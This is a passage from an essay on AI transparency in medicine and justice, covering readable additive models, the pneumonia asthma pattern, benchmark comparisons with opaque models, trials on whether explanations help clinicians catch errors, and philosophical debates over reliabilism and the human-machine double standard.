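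Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, fitted a model of this kind to the records of pneumonia patients. The baseline was about −2.2, or a 10% risk of death. Being 86 years old added 0.35, and a fever above 41.5°C added at least 1. For an 86-year-old with such a fever whose other inputs cancel out, the total is at least −0.85, a risk of about 30% or more. The model also had a few charts for pairs of inputs whose effects depend on each other. Cancer, for example, raised the risk more for young adults than for old ones.

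### The asthma pattern

In the mid-1990s, a research project compared methods of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. A less accurate system learned written rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die.

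Asthmatic patients with pneumonia did die at a lower rate than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked. Caruana (2017) pointed out in a talk that they also tended to seek care sooner. But a hospital that relied on the prediction that they were at lower risk might have sent them home, without the intensive care that had lowered their death rate.

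The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew ways to remove it, such as retraining without asthmatic patients, but they had no good way to find out what else the networks had learned. Pregnancy, for example, might also have appeared to lower the risk because pregnant women received extra care. They therefore chose logistic regression.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained their additive model on 9,847 patients from the same project and tested it on another 4,352. The model had 56 charts, and the asthma chart showed the same false protection. A doctor can set that chart to zero, or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk, without changing the others. Each chart averages zero over the training patients, so removing one doesn't push predictions up or down overall. The model also treated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain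 as protective, probably for similar reasons. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a talk by Caruana, nobody had noticed the chest pain pattern in the 1990s because the older system had learned no rule about it.

Ordinary testing would not have exposed the problem. The test patients had received the same care as the training patients, so a model scored better on them if it treated asthma as protective. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, noted that the unrepaired model would suit a health insurer, which wants to predict what happens under normal care. The case strongly supports premise 2, because a larger test of the same kind would only have made the false pattern look more certain. However, the data can't show how likely asthmatic patients are to die without intensive care, so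 a doctor who redraws the chart has to estimate it.

### Why a readable model may exist

On the pneumonia data, the additive model had an AUC of 0.857, against 0.849 for boosted trees, an opaque method that adds up many small decision trees. Rudin has a general argument for why such results are common. Data rarely single out one best model, and researchers call the group of nearly equal ones the Rashomon set, after a film whose characters give conflicting accounts of the same event. *Can we Agree?* (2023) defines it as

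R = {f in F such that L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε}

Here F is the set of models under consideration, L is the loss, f* is the best model, and ε is how much extra loss is acceptable. For example, if the loss is the error rate, and the best model misclassifies 30% of defendants, and ε is one percentage point, then the set contains every model in F that misclassifies at most 31%.

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) explains why a large Rashomon set, the set of models nearly as accurate as the best one, is likely to include a simple model. The argument assumes that every complex model has a simple one within a distance δ, measured by how much their predictions differ. If a ball of radius δ around a complex model fits inside the Rashomon set, the simple model in that ball is also in the set. A set with room for four separate balls therefore contains at least four simple models.

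Noise enlarges the set of models that predict about equally well, as *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) argues. If chance largely determines who is arrested again, even the best model will often be wrong, and many others will do about as well.

The proof depends on simple models coming close to complex ones, which may not be true of every task. It also allows "simple" to mean, for example, a polynomial with fewer terms, which a judge might not be able to read. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggests training several very different kinds of model as a practical check. If they all score about the same, the set is probably large and it is worth searching for a readable member.

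### What readability costs

On the Broward County data, the three-rule list and COMPAS made both kinds of error at similar rates, although COMPAS needs more than 130 answers about each person. If clerks got 1% of answers wrong, nearly three-quarters of COMPAS forms would contain a mistake, compared with about 3% of forms that ask only for age, sex and prior offences. But experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin thinks it would be readable if its owner published it. The comparison is therefore an example of a secret model that is no more accurate than a public one, but it is little evidence about complex learned models. Her better evidence is that standard machine learning methods and readable ones predict reoffending about equally well, for many definitions of reoffending and types of crime.

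Similar results exist for credit and medicine. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest in which entrants had to build a black box and then explain it. Readable models did just as well as black boxes, and an additive model won one of the prizes. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), an additive model scored 0.843 and the best opaque model 0.844. The additive model took a tenth of a second to assess 88,413 people, compared with 19 minutes for the opaque one.

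Readable models now fall clearly behind across a wider range of tabular datasets. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives results for 99 methods on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets, where the best additive model had an average rank of 55. Switching to the best method for each dataset would have cut the additive model's error by about 21% on average, compared with 17% for a well-tuned version of boosted trees and 4% for the leading model. For a model with an AUC of 0.85, closing 21% of the gap to a perfect score would raise the AUC to about 0.88.

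The additive model still performs almost as well as boosted trees, which were among the usual opaque choices when Rudin wrote. The best performers are now tabular foundation models, large neural networks that learn from huge numbers of tables, often artificial ones, and can then make predictions about a new table without retraining. As recently as *TabArena* (2025), tuned neural networks and boosted trees ranked highest.

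Additive models did better on a different benchmark, which has 300 datasets. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) built one that came 7th of 32 methods at classification and 11th of 29 at predicting quantities. They also tested it on kinds of case that they had removed from the training data. It lost less accuracy than boosted trees on 18 of 22 datasets, although two datasets account for more than half of its average advantage. Such robustness would be valuable in critical domains, where conditions often change. But opaque models can also be robust. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that tuned neural networks did best on data from later periods or from new groups, such as a hospital that was not in the training data.

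Images and text are much harder for readable models. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy when many inputs act together, and a pixel means almost nothing without its neighbours. A word's meaning also depends on the words around it. A model that scores words separately gives "pneumonia" the same points in "signs of pneumonia" and "no signs of pneumonia". Adding charts for pairs of words doesn't solve this, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words has about 50 million pairs. No readable model performs nearly as well as a large language model on tasks such as summarising a patient's notes.

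For images, Rudin proposed a neural network that compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. It might identify a sparrow because the head, throat and feathers each resemble those of a known sparrow. The network uses these comparisons to classify the picture, and she reported that such networks were about as accurate as ordinary ones. But it measures resemblance using learned representations, so a radiologist could see that it had matched two cloudy patches without knowing whether that was because both showed pneumonia or because both images came from portable machines.

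Rudin suggested banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate readable model exists. She also suggested a weaker rule requiring anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate readable methods are at the same task. The weaker rule suits the evidence better, because the accuracy gap between black boxes and readable models ranges from almost nothing in cardiovascular screening to very large in language. The reported figures would help a hospital decide whether a black box's extra accuracy is worth its opacity.

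### Too much to read

Caruana and colleagues also built an additive model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It performed almost exactly as well as boosted trees, but it had 4,456 terms, each with its own chart. Reading them all at one a minute would take 74 hours. They instead showed the six most important charts for each of three patients. These charts can help a doctor understand one prediction, but someone who sees only these charts could easily miss an error like the asthma one if it were in a chart that matters to few patients.

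Long rule lists are even harder to read, because each rule applies only if all the earlier ones do not. To know when the last of 100,000 rules applies, a reader would have to consider the other 99,999. Other supposedly transparent models can also be hard to read. MIRI's Luke Muehlhauser observed that a Bayesian network, which links events by their probabilities, may be no clearer than a large neural network if it has hundreds of nodes that correspond to no familiar concept.

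Koike (2026) points out in *BAM* that individual charts can also be too irregular to check against what experts know. His alternative allows only smooth, single-peaked charts, each covering at most two inputs. In a test on bicycle rentals, an additive model with one input per chart had a typical error of about 100 rentals. Adding charts for pairs of inputs cut this to 49, but the standard settings allow up to 65 such charts on top of the original 13. Koike's model used only 15 charts but had an error of 66, so even among readable models, one that is easier to check can be less accurate.

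A readable formula may also depend on a model that is not readable. The pneumonia records included findings from chest X-rays, such as a collapsed lung. If a neural network supplied that finding, a doctor could see how much it added to the risk but not why the network had reported it. Some newer methods deliberately combine the two kinds of model. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (2026) fits a simple formula to a foundation model's predictions and uses that model's learned representation to choose which past cases are similar. The reader can see the weight on every input, but not why those cases were chosen.

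A readable model can still be wrong. In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero, because staff had not measured it or had assumed it was normal. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, so no data supported the model's curve over that range. The researchers noticed this only because the curve looked odd. *FlagGAM* (2026) warns that learned rules can reflect bias or faulty measurement, and that people shouldn't treat them as diagnostic thresholds until experts have checked them.

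Experts can check a curve only if they have some idea of what it should look like. The asthma chart stood out because doctors already knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The same model showed the risk of death jumping at age 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggested that retirement might explain the first jump and that doctors treating patients over 85 differently might explain the second, but they could not rule out that the second was an artefact of the model.

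## Whether explanations help people know when to rely on a system

In tests on thousands of people, explanations have usually added little to what people achieve with a system's answer alone, and they have often made people more willing to accept wrong answers. Supporters of transparency expect a readable model or a good explanation to help people decide whether to follow a model's answer by revealing when it is wrong. A doctor on a ward has to make that decision quickly for one patient, without the hours that a doctor auditing a pneumonia model can spend on its charts.

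### Measuring appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means following a system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Following a wrong answer is over-reliance, and rejecting a right one is under-reliance. Researchers measure both errors by giving people cases with known answers and recording the system's advice and each person's decision.

In a hypothetical example, two groups of doctors each review 100 X-rays with a system that reports whether each patient has pneumonia and is correct on 80 of them. One group sees only the system's result, and the other also sees an explanation.

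| | Result only | Result and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| System right, doctor follows | 72 | 76 |
| System right, doctor overrides | 8 | 4 |
| System wrong, doctor follows | 8 | 16 |
| System wrong, doctor overrides | 12 | 4 |
| Correct decisions | 84 | 80 |
| Average trust rating, out of 5 | 3.4 | 4.1 |

The doctors who see explanations trust the system more than those who don't and agree with it 92 times instead of 80, but they make four more mistakes. They would have done equally well by accepting its advice every time. Someone who measured only trust or agreement would have concluded that the explanations helped.

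Average accuracy can be misleading too. Suppose the system were right about 980 of 1,000 X-rays, and both groups followed right and wrong results at the same rates as before. Explanations would then raise the number of correct decisions from 894 to 935, but the doctors would catch only four of the system's 20 errors instead of 12. A hospital that wants its doctors to catch the system's errors needs to know how many they catch.

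*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance from people's behavior. Explanations and other aids had a positive effect in seven studies, a negative effect in five and no clear effect in six. Twenty of the studies tested novices, so these are weaker evidence about trained staff.

Training doesn't make people immune to automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer without checking it enough. *Inequity in imaging*, a statement from a European Society of Radiology subcommittee, cites studies in which wrong AI output led radiologists to wrong decisions about mammograms, lung nodules and chest X-rays. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) wondered whether transparency might offer some protection, since a clinician who can retrace a recommendation can be held more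 accountable for following it. They called the effect of opacity on this kind of complacency an open empirical question.

### A formula for house prices

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 members of the public estimated apartment prices, most with help from a simple formula. In the first, 1,250 people estimated prices for apartments in New York. Some used a formula with two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others used one with eight. Within each group, half could read the formula and half saw only its predictions. A further group had no formula.

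People who could read the two-input formula were the best at guessing what it would predict. They also expressed more confidence in it than others did in the eight-input black box, but they didn't follow it more closely. On ordinary apartments, people with a model did better than people without one, but they would have done even better by copying its predictions.

The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it badly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who could see that figure gave estimates closer to the inflated price than people who saw only the prediction, even though the figure could have alerted them to the problem. For a one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms, people with no model made the best estimates, and people who could read the formula did worse than those who saw only the prediction. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices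 cut to a tenth, produced much the same results.

The researchers suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before learning there was a model, and those who then saw the formula were no worse than the others at correcting its errors. In the fourth, a short warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of rooms also removed the disadvantage. The experiments show that being able to read a model is not enough to make people notice its mistakes. They tested only one formula, on people with no professional stake in the answer, so they don't establish that a readable model would distract a doctor.

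### Can a person and an AI beat either alone?

Many earlier studies reported that explanations made people more accurate, but the AI in those studies was usually much better than the people. In one study, participants judging whether hotel reviews were fake were 51% accurate on their own and 75% accurate with AI help, while the AI alone reached 87%. Persuading people to agree with such a system improves their score even if they never learn to spot its errors.

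In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) chose cases on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words in the review.

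On the beer reviews, the AI was 84% accurate and people working alone were 82% accurate. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%. Adding highlighted words gave 88%, not a significant difference. Explanations tended to help when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. On the review tasks, highlights chosen by a person did no better than those produced by LIME, so unfaithful explanations can't have been the whole problem.

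The book reviews were a partial exception. When the AI was wrong, explaining its answer improved people's accuracy by about 5%. Most people could see the AI's mistakes on these reviews without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggested that this may have taught them to be wary of it.

### Trials with clinicians

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations help clinicians when a model has a serious, systematic fault. They randomised 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states, and showed them descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease each were to be the cause. Each clinician saw some predictions from a standard model and some from deliberately biased models.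 One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over.

Without AI, the clinicians were 73.0% accurate. The standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with explanations. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 with them. That difference of 2.3 points (the figures are rounded) could easily be chance, and its 95% confidence interval of −2.7 to 7.2 doesn't rule out a modest benefit from explanations. But even at the favourable end of the range for biased models with explanations, clinicians would be 4.9 points less accurate than with no AI.

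The explanations in this trial were heat maps of the X-ray. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heat maps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. These were clues that the AI was biased, but clinicians still failed to recover most of the lost accuracy.

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of explanation by asking 623 members of the public to tell melanoma from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 images, and the AI was right about ten of them. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after people saw the AI's advice.

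| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With an explanation written by a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Explanations that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong. Written explanations did better overall than the AI's answer alone because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. If the effects stayed the same, they would do worse than the answer alone once the AI's accuracy fell below about 58%. Most of the improvement came from recognising harmless moles, but the most serious mistake is missing a melanoma.

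In the same study, 153 primary care physicians did a harder task, typing their own diagnoses of various skin conditions. AI advice raised their accuracy by about 21 percentage points. Wrong advice barely reduced it, but this is weak evidence that they resisted bad advice, because they were only 11.5% accurate without AI and had few correct answers to lose. The 320 medical students who did the same task deferred to the AI more often than the physicians did, which is better evidence that expertise helps. Written explanations gave the physicians the smallest accuracy gain of any format, although the difference from showing the AI's answer alone was not significant. The explanations did bring the physicians' confidence closer to their actual accuracy.

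The strongest recent result in favour of explanations comes from radiology. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested 101 US radiologists on 20 difficult cases each. One group worked alone, and each of the others saw one kind of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis only, the five most likely diagnoses with short reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those who worked alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis.

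Part of that advantage may have come from better advice. GPT-4 was right about 16 of the 20 cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 15 when it didn't. The advantage remained when the researchers adjusted for the correctness of the advice. It was no longer statistically significant when they looked only at cases on which all formats were equally right or wrong, though this left out some cases where the advice mattered most.

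When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, the radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning followed the diagnosis 30% of the time, about the same as those given a brief answer. Those given the list of five followed the top diagnosis 80% of the time. So a long explanation doesn't always increase over-reliance, but its format can make a large difference.

### Results across many studies

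A meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), found that people do better with an explained AI system than with no help, but that explanations improve performance only slightly over the AI's answer alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true benefit may be smaller. The type of explanation alone made no significant difference across the studies.

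Medical imaging shows a similar pattern. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight studies, about 16% of its sample, as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions. It was 88.5% when they also saw heat maps, but this further increase was not statistically significant.

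Some positive results come from tests that could not have revealed over-reliance. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but all the advice in the study was correct. When all the advice is correct, any explanation that persuades people to agree with it will appear to help.

### Why explanations fail to expose errors

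People often treat the presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent. Psychologists had already found that people agree more with a claim when someone explains it, even if the explanation is wrong. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* calls this danger in medicine the "white box paradox", where a persuasive explanation of bad advice creates unwarranted trust. In the skin study, members of the public followed correct advice more readily when a language model had explained it, and this effect was clearest when dermatologists had rated the explanations as poor.

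Checking also takes time. If a system is wrong in one case out of 20 and checking an explanation takes two minutes, a doctor who catches every error still spends 40 minutes on checks for each one. After a long run of correct answers, it's reasonable for a busy person to stop looking closely. Participants in Bansal and colleagues' study spent about 17 seconds on each review, and a clinician with a full waiting room may not have much longer.

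Many explanations can't be checked against the case. A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced a network's output, but not how the network interpreted them. To use the map in the Jabbour trial, a clinician had to realise that a highlighted bone meant the model was judging age, and that this made its diagnosis unreliable. Sarah Jabbour, who led the trial, said that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating.

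Written explanations are easier to follow but can mislead in a different way. The language model in the skin study supported wrong diagnoses of melanoma by citing ambiguous clinical signs, such as a mole whose halves didn't match, more often than by inventing signs, which it rarely did. A member of the public could confirm that the mole was uneven and trust the diagnosis, without knowing that harmless moles can be uneven too, while a physician has other knowledge to check the explanation against.

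### What has worked better

Asking people to decide before they see the system's answer gives them a reason to study the case. In the house-price experiments, this removed the disadvantage of the readable formula. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this approach along with designs that made people wait for the AI's answer or request it. As a group, these designs reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best.

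The skin study gives weaker support for deciding before seeing the AI's answer. When the AI's answer came first, the share of people who were right only when the AI was right rose by 19 percentage points among physicians who saw written explanations. It rose by about eight points among the public, but that difference was not statistically significant. The order also made no significant difference to final accuracy. Deciding first is therefore a sensible precaution against anchoring, the pull of the first answer a person sees, but hospitals can't assume it will reduce mistakes.

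Showing uncertainty has clearer benefits when the system's confidence is reliable. In each of Bansal and colleagues' two sets of 50 reviews, the 25 on which the AI was less confident contained seven of its eight errors. A person could have caught most of the errors by concentrating on that half. The researchers first had to correct the AI's confidence scores because the original ones were unreliable. The AI made the eighth error in each set with high confidence, and a biased model may make many such errors. A separate warning that a case is unusual, like the one in the house-price experiment, can help even when the model is confident.

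Evidence also helps people when checking it is easier than solving the problem. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 731 people who solved mazes with an AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made a wrong route easy to spot. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations increased people's reliance on a language model's answers, both correct and incorrect, while sources reduced reliance on incorrect ones. A doctor can similarly check whether a cited test result supports the diagnosis.

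The best support probably depends on the work. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) concluded this and recommended judging a design by objective performance and how well people recover from the AI's errors, as well as by their confidence and trust.

### Human oversight as a safeguard

Hospitals and regulators often count a human reviewer as a second safeguard. The value of this safeguard depends on how often the reviewer catches the system's errors, which may have little to do with how well the reviewer performs alone. Suppose a system errs in one case in 100, and a doctor working independently would get one in ten of those cases wrong. Together they should miss one case in 1,000. But if the doctor sees the system's answer first and follows 80% of the wrong ones, the two checks are no longer independent, and together they miss eight cases in 1,000.

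An assurance case that relies on human review needs evidence that the people who will do the reviewing can catch realistic errors at their normal pace. A hospital could mix past cases in which the system was wrong into a training session and count how many of the errors its staff catch. It should also count how often they override correct outputs, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every error. If staff catch too few errors, the hospital needs another safeguard or a more reliable system, and adding explanations is unlikely to be enough.

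Wood and Rebera point out that a person can have formal authority over a system and still be unable to intervene. The person may not understand the system's effects, may not be able to monitor every step, or may be too slow, as any human would be in high-frequency trading. Laws that give an overseer the power to override a system don't ensure that the overseer will know when to do so.

Nearly all of these experiments tested people deciding individual cases, so they don't show that transparency is useless for safety. Engineers and auditors can use it to plan further tests. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did this when designing their experiments. They could see that the formula placed too much value on bathrooms, so they knew which apartments would expose its errors, and they noted that this would have been harder with a black box.

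Inspection has also revealed faults in medical models. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from a large collection of hospital records. Examining the model showed that a visit from a priest was a strong predictor of imminent death. The pattern was real, but the predictions could go wrong if a hospital changed how it arranged religious visits. An engineer who finds such a pattern can remove that input before hospitals use the model, which protects patients even if their doctors never see an explanation.

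## Whether a good record can replace transparency

Premise 3 of the argument for transparency is that tests leave a gap in the evidence, which only openness about how a system was made, how it is run and how it works can fill. Some philosophers think that evidence of reliability can fill the gap by itself, as it does for medicines when nobody can explain how they work. Others point out that people can't fully explain their own decisions either, and see no reason to hold software to a higher standard.

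### Medicines nobody could explain

Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before researchers discovered, in 1971, how it relieves pain. Psychiatrists still don't know exactly why lithium helps people with bipolar disorder. London (2019) emphasised in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* that many common treatments work in ways that patients, doctors and researchers don't fully understand. Critics of black boxes often expect experts to ground each decision in knowledge of causes and the principles of their field. Medicine frequently can't meet that standard, and doctors use the treatments anyway because trials show that they help. If that is acceptable, a hospital could also use an opaque diagnostic model that trials have shown to help.

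Acting on a plausible explanation can even do harm. In the 1980s many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because these often precede sudden death. In 1989 a large randomised trial found that patients taking either of two such drugs were more likely to die than patients taking a placebo.

Véliz and colleagues accept that doctors used aspirin long before they understood it, but they note two differences between aspirin and algorithms. Aspirin works the same way from year to year, while many algorithms change as they take in new data, so an old trial may not apply to a new version. How an algorithm works also depends on the people who build it, rather than being a fact of nature, so a hospital can reasonably ask a developer why it didn't build a readable model instead.

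The comparison also sets a demanding standard of evidence. Makers of new drugs normally have to show a benefit in controlled trials, but few medical AI devices have comparable evidence. Regulators also know what is in a pill, how the manufacturer makes it and which side effects doctors have reported. The comparison is a good reply to anyone who thinks people must know how a system works before they rely on it, but it doesn't help a developer who offers only test scores or keeps failures secret.

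Some authors have suggested that favouring readable medical AI may be a "lethal prejudice", because it could reduce accuracy. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* replies that clinicians may prefer a readable system to a more accurate black box, which gives designers a reason to build one. Suppose doctors working alone are right in 85% of cases, an opaque model in 95% and a readable model in 92%. If doctors follow the opaque model in half of all cases, they will be right 90% of the time. If they follow the readable one in nine cases out of ten, they will be right about 91% of the time. This advantage disappears if doctors come to follow both models equally often, so the defence depends on how clinicians behave.

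### Computational reliabilism

*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) defends opaque medical AI with a theory called computational reliabilism. The theory holds that people are justified in believing a system's results if those results are trustworthy most of the time, even if nobody can follow how the system produces them. Durán had earlier developed the theory with Nico Formanek for computer simulations.

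Suppose a black box calculates chemotherapy doses. According to the theory, hospital staff may believe that a dose is right because the system reliably gives right doses. The formal statement compares a reliable system with an unreliable one that has been lucky so far:

P(next results trustworthy | system is reliable) > P(next results trustworthy | earlier results were right by luck)

Few people would dispute this inequality. It is harder to show that the dose calculator is reliable and not just lucky. The theory uses four indicators to do this, and the table lists them with what an outsider would need to check each one.

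| Indicator | For the dose calculator | What an outsider needs |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Comparing its answers with known solutions and with experimental data | Test cases, methods and results |
| Robustness analysis | Finding out whether a result reflects core features of the model or is an artefact | Freedom to vary the model or its inputs |
| History of successes and failures | Looking at how well its methods have worked before | Version histories and incident reports |
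| Expert knowledge | Asking cancer specialists to judge the system | The experts' names, evidence and disagreements |

Durán and Jongsma put most weight on expert knowledge, because medicine depends on it and because a system's reliability varies between institutions. They note that IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen. But if experts can only compare a system's answers with their own opinions, they are poor judges of a system that outperforms them, because they will count its answer as an error whenever it is right and they are wrong.

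They use "transparency" to mean methods that make a black box's inner workings interpretable, and argue that such methods can't justify trust. A heat map or a simplified model usually comes from a second program. A doctor who doesn't understand how the first program works understands the second no better, so the second program would also have to be explained.

This argument proves less than it seems to. If a good record can justify trust in a black box, it can also justify trust in an explanation method, and researchers can test such methods, as they have with saliency maps. The argument also doesn't apply to models that people can read directly, which need no second program to explain them. Durán and Jongsma object that insisting on such models might defeat the purpose of using AI, but that depends on how much less accurate those models would be.

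### What the record leaves out

Véliz and colleagues noticed a tension in the theory. Its defenders write that it "does not require transparency", but later call transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing reliability. These statements are compatible only if they refer to different kinds of transparency. People need test results, version histories and incident reports to assess the four indicators, but they don't need to interpret a model's weights. A consistent version of the theory would therefore drop only the requirement to know how a model works, and would still require openness about how developers made it and how operators run it.

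A reliable model can also become unreliable when circumstances change. Véliz and colleagues imagine a model that learns to treat doubtful cancer scans as serious if the patient lives near a toxic factory. Suppose that 80 out of every 100 such patients have a serious cancer. The factory then closes and the number falls to 20, but the model still labels all 100 as serious. Eighty patients now have unnecessary surgery, and since most of them recover, the model's record looks excellent. They argue that only a randomised trial would expose the overtreatment, by showing that patients treated without the model did just as well with fewer operations. A list of the model's inputs would also help, because an engineer who knew that the model used postcodes, and heard that the factory had closed, would know what to check.

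Durán and Jongsma themselves stress that even a justified belief doesn't settle what to do. Suppose an algorithm correctly predicts that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis. Out of caution, some doctors would give antibiotics immediately and others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects.

The commentators think that belief and action are harder to separate than this. A diagnostic model may include a judgement about what counts as a healthy body, and a model that recommends chemotherapy may include one about how much pain a longer life is worth. Doctors and patients can't discuss these judgements unless they can discover them. Durán and Jongsma blame such problems on a lack of choice, not on opacity. They suggest that a system should rank several suitable treatments and that patients should learn the risks of each. That would help, but patients also need to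 know what the ranking is based on. A developer can tell them, for example, that it is based on expected years of life, without explaining the model's weights.

Another worry is that people will trust a reliable black box too much. Experiments support this worry, but it is a weak argument for transparency because explanations have often failed to reduce over-reliance. In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), Durán and Jongsma attributed some of the reservations about their theory to a practice "too deeply rooted in transparency". They may be right about the field's habits, but a hospital still can't verify a developer's record without access to it.

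Computational reliabilism is a good account of what a doctor may believe about a model when independent testers have examined the same version in a similar hospital. It does not justify vendors in withholding the evidence. It also can't justify confidence about failures too rare for any feasible amount of testing to reveal, unless engineers add evidence from the system's design.

### Are people any more transparent?

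A defendant can't look inside a judge's brain. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suspect that critics of opaque algorithms overestimate how transparent human decisions are. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out their argument in three steps:

1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
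2. If they are, it is a mistake to demand that they be more transparent.
3. So the demand is a mistake.

The evidence for the first step comes from psychology. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, describes experiments in which people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter then used sleight of hand to show them the face they had rejected, and asked them to explain their choice. Most people didn't notice the switch and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. Zerilli and colleagues likewise hold that people often misunderstand their own motives and make up reasons afterwards.

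People usually justify a decision by citing beliefs and goals. A hiring committee might say that a candidate lacks experience, and nobody expects it to describe its members' neurons. Zerilli and colleagues still want explanations of algorithms, but they want them to work at this level instead of describing a system's "architectural innards".

Hill rejects the second step. Even if people and AI systems are equally opaque, their opacity may not be equally dangerous. Human minds evolved slowly in similar environments, and their hidden processes are much the same from person to person, whereas AI systems change quickly and developers train them on different data for different goals. Hill takes an extreme example from writers who fear that advanced AI could destroy humanity: no person would decide to turn the universe into paper clips, but a system that followed its instructions in a strange way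 might. In a more everyday example, people discriminate in fairly predictable ways, but software might discriminate in new ways that are harder to detect.

This overstates how uniform and safe people are. Judges can reach very different decisions in similar cases, and human leaders have made catastrophic decisions. But people have centuries of experience with each other's mistakes, and have developed licences, second opinions and appeals to deal with them. A radiologist's diagnosis is very unlikely to depend on the metal marker at the edge of an X-ray, while a neural network's may. Hill grants that opaque AI might not differ from people in any relevant way if only one kind existed, it changed as slowly as people do, and people had observed it long enough to predict it as well as they predict each other. Developers could therefore earn a more relaxed standard by changing their models less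 often.

There are also practical reasons to ask for fuller explanations from machines than from people. Suppose a driverless car brakes hard on an empty road because of a faulty sensor. People might accept "I thought I saw someone" from a human driver. The equivalent answer about the car may be true, but it doesn't identify the faulty part. Engineers need to find that part because they can repair it across the whole fleet, whereas they can't replace part of a driver's visual system.

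A technical detail can also hide an injustice. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported on a program that US health systems used to help select patients for extra care. The program measured need by expected medical spending, but Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same expected spending, so it underestimated their need. An explanation that a patient's "need is low" would have sounded reasonable and concealed the mistake. To find it, inspectors had to know what the program predicted, which a developer can state in one sentence.

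Judges also have a right to privacy that limits how far anyone may probe their thoughts. This limit doesn't apply to a bail program, so an inspector can run it 10,000 times with altered inputs. Holding software to the same standard as judges would mean giving up evidence that is fairly easy to collect.

### Reasons as commitments

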